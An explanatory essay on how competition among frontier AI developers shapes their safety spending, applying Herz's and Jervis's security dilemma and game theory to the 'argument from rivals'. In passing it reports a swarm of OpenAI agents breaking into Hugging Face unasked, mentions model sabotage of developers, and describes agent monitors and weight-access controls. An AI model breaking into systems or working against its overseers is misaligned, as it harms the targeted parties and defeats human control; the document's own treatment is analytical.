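# The security dilemma and safety spending at frontier AI developers

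## What frontier AI developers do for safety, and why rivals enter the argument

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Every such developer gives some of its chips, staff and time to safety. It tests its models for dangerous abilities, guards them against theft, trains them to behave as it intends and monitors what they do. People inside and outside the industry dispute how much of this is enough, and developers repeatedly cite competitors when explaining their own choices. They argue that a company that tests for longer or slows down alone will fall behind others that do neither, without making the world any safer.

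The argument from rivals is that a developer should weaken a safety practice because its competitors will not match it. It is related to the security dilemma in international relations, in which steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond and all end up worse off.

### The developers and the path to release

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's supply of AI chips, counts five developers as the best-resourced: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta. All are American. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably used less than half. Chinese developers trail the five by a shrinking margin and mostly release open-weight models,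 which anyone can download and run.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This process produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so developers worry about theft.

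A developer's own staff use a new model before the public does, and this internal use now matters a great deal. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. A separate copy of Claude did the rating, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but by this count Claude was already helping to build a successor that no customer had seen.

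Developers also often release models in steps. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first and that wider access for defensive work would follow. The general release came on 3 September 2026.

### Four kinds of safety work

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after people start to use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the Astra launch, gives a typical result. The company found that, with the right tools and access, Astra can discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore rated Astra's cyber capability "Critical", a level none of its earlier models had reached, and strengthened its protections.

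Model security protects the weights, and the methods behind them, from theft. Anthropic's policy page still carries plans from October 2024 under which no employee should have standing access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who needs access must use a hardware key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access is temporary. The plans also include fake model weights as bait to expose intruders.

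Alignment work is research and training meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend. For Astra, OpenAI made changes all the way from the mix of data in pre-training to the grading in reinforcement learning. It then replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company in simulation, and Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it. (The replay itself is an evaluation. The four kinds run into one another constantly, since nobody can tell whether alignment work has succeeded without testing.)

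Monitoring covers models in use. Anthropic runs one system that checks the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) before they take effect. In August 2026, according to IT之家, this system examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

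### Where developers write it down

The public learns about most of this from three kinds of document, all of which the developers write themselves.

A safety framework is a standing policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, is the source of the "Critical" level. The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a table. One row covers models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic lists filters on the model's answers, access controls and precautions against theft of the weights. Another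 column lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which in several places is more than Anthropic commits to doing alone.

A system card describes one model at the time of its release, stating what the developer tested, what it found and which safeguards it attached. Such cards can run past 200 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

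Risk reports are newer and more ambitious than system cards, which mostly give results. In a risk report, the developer has to argue from those results to an overall level of risk and say whether the benefits of its models justify it. Anthropic published its first, *Risk Report* (2026), in February. Its argument begins with sabotage, the possibility that a model might quietly work against its own developer. Another section covers models that automate research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that section in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It found that Anthropic's models had already reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so the section's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

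Six months later Anthropic corrected the February report. It had discovered that conversations on the platforms where contractors rate its models had run without the filters against biological weapons. The Next Web reported 133 million such conversations in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it changed its assessment for February from "very low" to "low" and warned that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The company was candid in correcting the report, but a developer can only report on the parts of its operation that it has thought to examine.

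### One pool of chips, people and weeks

Safety spending is the compute, staff and calendar time that a developer devotes to safety work, plus the revenue it forgoes to do that work. The developer could use all of these for other purposes.

Compute, the processing capacity of a developer's chips, shows the competition most plainly, because training, experiments, customers' requests and safety work all draw on the same stock. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish how they divide it, and they give a made-up example of such a disclosure:

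| Use of compute | Share in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Research and development that raises capability | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% |
| Research and development with little effect on capability | 4% |
| Idle (spares, downtime, new racks not yet in use) | 7% |

Except for the idle share, chip time used in one row is unavailable to the others. As a real example, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company added, according to IT之家, that safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor guide to the company's total safety effort.

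Monitoring draws on this pool for as long as the model is in use. OpenAI added a misbehaviour monitor to all customer use of Astra in which the model uses tools, and it acknowledges a "significant compute cost". Developers look for ways to use less compute. In plans that Anthropic published in 2024, a small model reads everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a larger one.

Evaluation also uses chips, but time is scarcer. Astra had to pass an alignment check before OpenAI's staff could use it. When a model does a good part of the research, each week spent waiting for that check slows work on the next model. Deadlines can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's first safety framework required it to repeat its evaluations every three months. It finished one round three days late, said the extra days had improved the results, and then lengthened the interval to six months so its teams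 would not have to rush.

Model security burdens developers mainly by slowing research. Researchers who want to run an experiment must wait for each approval before they can access the weights, and sometimes the work has to stop altogether. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its tightened controls.

Alignment work requires training runs and, above all, researchers, many of whose skills could also be used to make models more capable. It is also the hardest of the four to count as a pure cost, because it can improve the product. OpenAI reports that Astra is much less likely than its predecessor to delete data or make an unauthorised transaction, which paying customers want as much as safety teams do. Dean and Larsen face the same difficulty when sorting workloads, and they count compute for projects that improve both safety and capability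 as capability compute.

### How rivals come in

For a developer with no competitors, this would be an ordinary budgeting problem, in which a slower launch meant losing some revenue and convenience. When several companies sell similar products, a company that delays can also lose its market position. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes the pressure on them to justify those valuations by repeatedly releasing better models. Falling behind can affect revenue within months. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls a slowdown and attributes partly to a period when its models compared less well with those of its rivals.

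The companies' version of the argument concerns safety as well as lost sales. In the safety framework that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that careful companies could then no longer carry out safety research. Restraint by one company could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic says in the same passage that this situation has not yet arisen, but it thinks it likely and is preparing for it.

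Three weeks later, on 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that America's AI developers were coming to agree that progress might soon need to slow, "but no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". The report was prompted by "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. They asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development, but did not offer to slow down by themselves.

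Governments reason the same way about one another. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

This argument may be right, but it invites suspicion because it excuses the people who make it. If competition prevents a company from being careful, the company should welcome a law that binds every competitor. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, says that the companies spent years stalling such laws. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", he says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. Axios also reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed in September to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

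Whether they are right depends on whether their reasoning holds and whether the practices in question slow a developer down. The reasoning holds only if rivals would press on, they would take the lead, and the result would be worse than if nobody had held back. A pause in training clearly slows a developer down, at least for a while. It is much less obvious that requiring a second signature for access to the weights does, or running a monitor that blocks one action in 47,000. If a practice doesn't make a developer lose ground, its rivals' conduct is no reason to drop it.

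## The security dilemma and the games it is confused with

In July 2026 Axios called AI developers' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Other writers call it a race to the bottom or a security dilemma. These terms describe different problems, and the differences matter in practice. For example, a promise that would reassure a frightened rival may have no effect on one that only wants to win.

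### Herz and Jervis

John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He was writing about groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Even if they all want only safety, each group worries about attack and acquires power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the group more to worry about.

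Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the idea into a theory. He defined the dilemma as the problem that many of the things a state does to become more secure make other states less secure. This problem rarely arises in private life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. But Britain depended on imports and needed a navy strong enough to keep the sea lanes open, and such a navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British correctly saw it as a weapon aimed at them, but they overlooked how long Germany's own trade and colonies had been vulnerable to the British navy.

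States make the problem worse by misreading each other. A state that arms for defence assumes everyone else knows its purpose, and concludes that anyone who objects must be planning an attack. Jervis quotes US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told senators in 1949 that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

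In a 1976 book, Jervis described two ways that misjudging an adversary can lead to war. In the spiral model, both sides want safety but exaggerate each other's hostility, so threats meant to restrain the other side frighten it into arming further. In the deterrence model, one side really is an aggressor, and concessions persuade it that nobody will resist. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a state adopts a policy in the false belief that it will make the other side comply. The remedies are opposite, because the reassurance that stops a spiral encourages an aggressor. Jervis thought the British treated Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they explained the First World War.

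### Attack, defence and telling them apart

According to Jervis, two variables determine how severe the dilemma is.

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, a state can answer its neighbour's build-up with a smaller one of its own, the neighbour's next response is smaller still, and the build-up gradually stops. If attack has the advantage, each response is larger than the last and states have reason to strike first. Beliefs about which has the advantage matter as much as the facts. Europe's leaders in 1914 thought that attack did, but trenches and machine guns favoured defence. If they had known this, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

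The other variable is whether anyone can tell attack and defence apart. Forts cannot be used to invade, so a state that relies on them protects itself and shows that it has no plans for conquest. Most weapons are harder to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought this went too far but accepted that in many cases nobody can tell which it is.

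Together the variables give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety must behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but a mild one: states can often be safe at the same time |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, and a build-up gives warning of it | Doubly stable |

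Jervis placed most of history in the top right and thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, added that when defence has the advantage, every state adopts defensive measures, so those measures reveal little about a state's intentions. A state then has to make a large concession to show that it is harmless.

### Fear and greed

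All of this assumes that the parties want to be safe. The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a state "greedy" if it would expand even when it felt perfectly secure. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) notes that the usual advice is to deter a greedy state, and that the security dilemma arises when the other state is insecure. A purely greedy party threatens others because it wants what they have, and reassurance would not change that, so it is not in a security dilemma.

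Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that there is no security dilemma once a greedy state is present. Glaser disagreed in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), because a state can be both greedy and insecure. Such states are the hardest to deal with, since pressure frightens them and weakness tempts them. Glaser argued that a unilateral concession to a secure, greedy state is always a mistake, but that with a greedy and insecure one, the reduction in fear could outweigh the loss of military strength. In his 2024 article, he suggests that Russia may be a state of this second kind, since it wanted Ukraine in any case and NATO's expansion also made it feel insecure.

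### Two games that differ in their top two outcomes

Game theory reduces a situation to the choices open to each party and the value each party places on the results. The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, comes from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so one who understands the game will leave only if he doubts that the others will stay.

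In the prisoner's dilemma, each party's first choice is to defect while the other cooperates. According to Jervis, fear is the only reason to defect in the stag hunt, while in the prisoner's dilemma parties may also defect in the hope of gain.

In the table below, "holding back" means keeping up safety spending even though it slows development, and "racing" means cutting that spending to go faster. The numbers are illustrative and show what one developer gets. Its rival faces the same choices.

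| Outcome for the developer | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2*p* + 1, so *p* must be greater than one half. A developer that puts the chance at 60% should hold back (2.4 against 2.2), and one that puts it at 40% should race (1.6 against 1.8).

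In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p*. Racing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is better by 1 for any value of *p*. No level of trust makes holding back the better choice, because even a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint gains by racing. This holds when the parties play once, but if they expect to play repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile.

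The threshold of one half depends on the numbers chosen. If holding back alone meant ruin, so that the 0 in the assurance column became −3, the developer would need to be more than 80% sure that its rival would hold back. Having more rivals also makes holding back harder to justify. Suppose there are five developers, each decides independently, and a single racer spoils the result for the rest. For the odds that all four of the others hold back to be better than even, a developer must think each of them is more than about 84% likely to do so. An industry can therefore end up racing even if every company in it would prefer not to and thinks each of the others will probably hold back.

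A race to the bottom is a process, and it can start under either set of payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how it would happen among AI companies. One company cuts its safety work to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their own safety work to recover. The cuts could continue until winning is barely worthwhile. Researchers use formal race models to try to work out how far the cuts go, which depends on factors such as the gap between the companies. A price war works the same way, but it benefits customers, while cuts to safety can harm people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which profit from reaching the market early too, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation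 is that regulators, courts and customers make a dangerous drug expensive for the company that sells it.

None of this requires the parties to misunderstand each other. The security dilemma, by contrast, explains how parties that want only safety come to fear one another. It can make an assurance game that should end well end badly.

### What a developer might be afraid of

Capability alarms rival AI developers the way weapons alarm neighbouring states. It can take the form of a bigger cluster of chips, a stronger model, or more research handed over to AI. Safety spending is closer to a purely defensive measure, since no competitor is less safe because a company guards its weights carefully or tests for another month. If developers are in a security dilemma, it works through capability. One developer builds a stronger model to avoid being at a rival's mercy, the rival speeds up in response,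 and safety spending suffers at both.

A rival's lead is the threat most like a military one. Askell and colleagues consider what would happen if progress came in sudden jumps, and imagine a company more than a decade ahead of everyone else in cyber attack and defence. Such a company could undermine its competitors or seize resources. If this is what developers fear, whatever each one does to protect itself endangers the others, as Herz described.

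A developer may instead fear a rival's carelessness, since a badly tested model could harm everyone. It should then be pleased when the rival spends more on safety, much as Britain and France were pleased to see each other arm after Hitler's rise. Racing gives the careless company a reason to hurry, so it makes sense only if being ahead lets the careful company do something useful, such as safety research that requires the best models. Anthropic's July 2026 framework relies on that condition.

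Losing market share can threaten a developer's survival, because a company that cannot pay for its chips will not stay at the frontier. But Jervis warns that security defined this broadly is competitive almost by definition. He quotes a French spokesman of 1930 who counted economic interests and the world's respect as part of his country's security. Market share is competitive in the same way, since no arrangement can give every developer more of it. If a developer calls every lost sale a safety problem, its fear becomes very hard to distinguish from greed.

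Jervis's variables carry over fairly well. The question about attack and defence becomes one about what happens to a developer that falls behind. In his account, the harm a party would suffer by cooperating while others defect drives the dilemma most strongly, and a party that can survive that harm can wait and see. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued similarly that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market late often do well, partly because they can learn from the leader's research. The shrinking gap between Chinese and American developers suggests that this happens in AI too. But models now do a growing part of the research on their successors, and if that continues, a small lead might widen by itself.

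The other variable is visibility, and rivals can see little of a developer's safety work. They can see that the developer has bought many chips but not what share goes to safety, and the same chips and researchers can be used for safety or capabilities. The quality of the result is also hard to judge. According to Askell and colleagues, customers are as badly placed to check a complex AI model as they are to check aviation software, and the company itself may be overconfident. Publishing a safety framework is of limited help. A dozen companies have done so, and if careless companies can do it as easily as careful ones, Montgomery's point about defensive measures applies. Without better tools for observing safety work, developers belong in the top row of Jervis's table.

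### Five conditions that favour cooperation

Askell and her co-authors all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper. They define cooperation as each company keeping its spending on responsible development at an acceptable level. The companies can still compete over everything else.

They write the general condition for cooperating as *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Here *a* is the value of mutual cooperation, *b* of cooperating alone, *c* of defecting alone and *d* of mutual defection. Five changes make the condition easier to meet, and each acts on one letter:

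- **High trust:** the company thinks it more likely that others will cooperate (*p* rises).
- **Shared upside:** mutual cooperation is worth more (*a* rises).
- **Low exposure:** cooperating alone costs less (*b* rises).
- **Low advantage:** taking advantage of a cooperative rival brings in less (*c* falls).
- **Shared downside:** mutual defection is worse for everyone (*d* falls).

The familiar ways of making products safer work by changing these terms. Customers who pay more for a safe product raise *a* and *b*, while fines and lawsuits lower *c* and *d*. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 2 on any company that races turns the 4 into 2 and the 1 into −1. Holding back is then better by 1 whatever the rival does, so neither company has to trust the other.

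Trust and distrust are also self-reinforcing, because a company that extends or withdraws trust gives others a reason to do the same. Openness about intentions and actions therefore affects whether others cooperate. Cooperation is harder when two companies are closely matched, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to decide which of them leads.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge their simplifications. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they admit that it may bring none. Real companies choose how much to spend on safety, not simply whether to cooperate, and a company that fails to foresee the effects of its cuts may defect unintentionally. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They do not believe this, but they use it as a worst case because other motives usually favour caution. They also warn that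 treating companies this way can help make the assumption true.

### Which game are developers in?

The Axios article chooses the prisoner's dilemma on the grounds that everyone may be safer if all slow down together and that anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both reasons apply equally to the assurance game, because in both columns of the payoff table mutual restraint ranks above mutual racing and lone restraint ranks last. The games differ in whether a developer would rather be ahead of a careful rival or be careful alongside it, which the article does not address.

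The argument that frontier AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma rests on money and speed. Leading developers are preparing to sell shares, and a company that pulled ahead while its competitors paused to test would win their customers. Repeated play can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, but Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round, with no later chance to punish a defector.

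The case for the assurance game rests on what the people involved say they fear. If a catastrophe would harm the leader along with everyone else, a lead gained by skipping tests is worth less than shared caution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in July that pacing is "in everyone's interest". Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Developers have also interacted repeatedly so far, through successive releases, and each has had chances to respond to what the others did.

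Such statements are weaker evidence than they seem. Jervis observes that players in a prisoner's dilemma would also give up the power to defect if everyone else had to, so support for a rule that binds everyone fits either game. Opposition to such a rule is more informative because it fits neither. A company that resists a restraint its rivals would share may prefer the race, but it may also think that the rule is bad or that foreign competitors would escape it.

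Some developers may instead be playing what Jervis and others call chicken, which differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that mutual racing is the worst outcome, worse even than losing. Each side would still most like to race while the other holds back, but a side that is sure the other will race does better to hold back. (The same change to the assurance game would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.) If a developer believes two reckless competitors are far more dangerous than one, a rival's racing gives it a reason for restraint, which reverses the argument from rivals.

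The developers need not all be in the same game. Most plausibly, each company has mixed motives, like Glaser's mixed states, in proportions that differ between companies. Glaser noted in 1997 that when a party that wants only safety faces a greedy rival, it starts to see value in gaining ground for its own protection, so its preferences shift from those of the stag hunt to those of the prisoner's dilemma. One greedy developer could therefore be enough to make the frightened ones behave as if they were greedy too.

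Leaving out one of the options can also lead to the wrong answer. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covers the cases in which only Britain builds a line, only Russia does, and both do, and it concludes that Britain should build. It omits the case in which neither builds. A developer makes the same mistake if it compares racing with stopping alone and leaves out the possibility that all developers stop.

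## The argument from rivals, premise by premise

A developer that weakens a safety practice because its competitors will not match it relies on four premises:

1. Rivals will go on at the same speed whatever we do.
2. Holding back would cost us our position.
3. The world is worse off if they lead instead of us.
4. This practice slows us enough to matter.

If all four premises are true, dropping the practice may make the world safer. But each is a separate factual claim, and a company can be right about three of them and still be wrong to drop the practice.

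### The case at its strongest

The argument applies even to a company that cares only about preventing a catastrophe. Suppose the company believes that somebody will build very powerful AI soon and that the danger depends mostly on how careful the leader is. It should then want to lead, and should be willing to give up some caution to do so. If it were in fifth place, it couldn't study the most capable models or set an example that anyone would follow.

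Dario Amodei has defended much of this reasoning, although he also wants AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His company has similarly argued that a pause by a single developer "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary on the September essay) but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing.

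In the China version of the argument, countries take the place of companies. In a ChinaTalk interview about American AI legislation, Amodei said the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct". In his January 2026 essay, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes China as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state and the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. Anthropic argued in a policy paper in May that democracies must lead in AI, that they already have far more compute, and that their main task is to avoid squandering this advantage.

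According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote in September that the democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slowed down more than that, he argued, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. This is a more careful claim than "we cannot slow down because of China". It treats the lead as time the democracies can spend on safety, so the length of the lead matters a great deal.

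### Would rivals carry on regardless?

China's first response supports the premise. Its foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Leicht adds that some American developers had not joined the consensus either, and that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer defected.

American rivals responded differently. Within nine hours of Amodei's September essay, by Berkowitz's account, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction. Musk had not joined the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown. Endorsing an essay takes little effort, but Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, a decision that could put the company at a disadvantage.

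In January Amodei thought a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going, but by September he was proposing one. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. In the ChinaTalk interview he had said that both countries would keep pushing ahead "absent very strong evidence of danger". Singer thinks China's position may also change once its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Rivals' determination to continue therefore depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is, and several American developers changed their view of the danger within months.

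Governments have misjudged their rivals before. In 1939, refugee physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and their warnings helped start the American programme. The German army gave up hope of a wartime bomb in 1942, but the Americans did not learn how little Germany had achieved until late 1944, when an intelligence mission found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the project because of the German threat, then left it, though almost all of his colleagues stayed.

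The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was about to build far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence analysts had used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had more, but it still went on to deploy a thousand new Minuteman missiles.

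Analysts have also underestimated rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Secrecy makes large errors likely, and a programme begun out of fear of a rival can continue long after the fear has proved wrong. AI developers can at least try out each other's released models, but they know much less about what their rivals are training.

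When speed makes an accident more likely, a developer that races because it overestimates its rival takes on extra danger unnecessarily. A defender of the premise might say that so much uncertainty makes it prudent to assume the worst about a rival, but that would be true only if racing carried no risk of its own.

Asserting the premise can also make it true. A company that says its rivals will never slow down is telling them that it won't either. In the assurance game with the illustrative payoffs given earlier, a developer holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Two developers that each put the chance at 55% would both hold back. If talk of an unstoppable race lowered both estimates to 45%, both would race, even though their preferences hadn't changed.

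Staff can come to believe it too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told *Time* about an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) quotes him and compares today's race with one in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. Bengio writes that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

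### Would holding back cost the lead?

This premise is plausible among American companies, which sell similar products to the same customers. People who have worked on safety inside these companies also believe it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for the nonprofit evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that "competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

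Anthropic's history is hard to reconcile with the idea that any restraint is ruinous. Amodei wrote in November that the company had, at many points, given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a sharp critique of Amodei, wrote that Anthropic was currently winning the race. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public on 19 November. If Amodei and Karpf are both right, a company can hold back repeatedly and still lead. Anthropic might have been further ahead without that restraint, or its reputation for caution might have attracted staff and customers.

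The same premise looks weaker when the rival is China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's lead of a few months in research matters less than its roughly nine-to-one advantage in compute. A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American company does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The company could therefore give up part of its lead to work on safety and security, then either match China's pace with a fraction of its own compute or outpace China again.

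Parrack also doubts that going slower makes a developer late. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. If Chinese developers can copy American model weights or research secrets, they can also close much of the gap very quickly. Slowing down would give American companies time to improve their model security.

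Parrack calls this analysis preliminary and considers several ways it could fail. China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls on chips might break down, or the United States might slow too much and lose its lead by accident. The nine-to-one advantage is also national, so it doesn't help an American developer whose main competitor is another American developer with a similar number of chips. A company that holds back is therefore more likely to lose its position to American rivals, which a single American law could bind, than to foreign ones.

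### Would the world be worse off if the rival led?

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and disputes a passage in which Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The second is that, even if they avoided those risks, China would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones.

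Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would be leading in. One country might have the top-scoring model on benchmarks while another uses more AI in its factories, has better defences against cyberattack or has a stronger robotics industry. A drone fleet needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as a good model. For Bauschard, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could disable American weapons through cyberattacks that the United States could neither detect nor recover from, but may not have one if it were only a few months ahead on a general ranking.

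Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then imagining that Chinese AI would obey the state. This is not quite fair, since Amodei allows that Chinese AI could be dangerous either because nobody controls it or because the Chinese government does. Amodei's description of American companies is harder to defend. He says they are carefully preventing alignment risks in the same essay in which he describes the Hugging Face attack and acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

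Another objection concerns authoritarianism. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that, by Amodei's own account, the people most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression in China are the Chinese. How a government treats its own citizens doesn't establish that it threatens other countries. The objection succeeds against anyone who infers from surveillance at home that China is a danger abroad. But Amodei's point about drones concerns military power, which would worry China's neighbours however China was governed. American power worries China for the same reason. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. An overwhelming American lead could therefore provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent.

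When the rivals are companies, the premise is that one developer is more careful than the others, which any developer can claim about itself. Bengio writes that each American company believes it must build the technology first because no one else would use it morally. He rejects this claim for all of the companies and for both countries, arguing that none of them is prepared to build such systems safely.

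If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five may use the belief to justify going faster. They may all be sincere, because a company sees its own safety work from the inside but mostly sees its rivals' products and accidents. It also has a strong interest in concluding that it is the most careful. Bengio admits that he once reasoned this way, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

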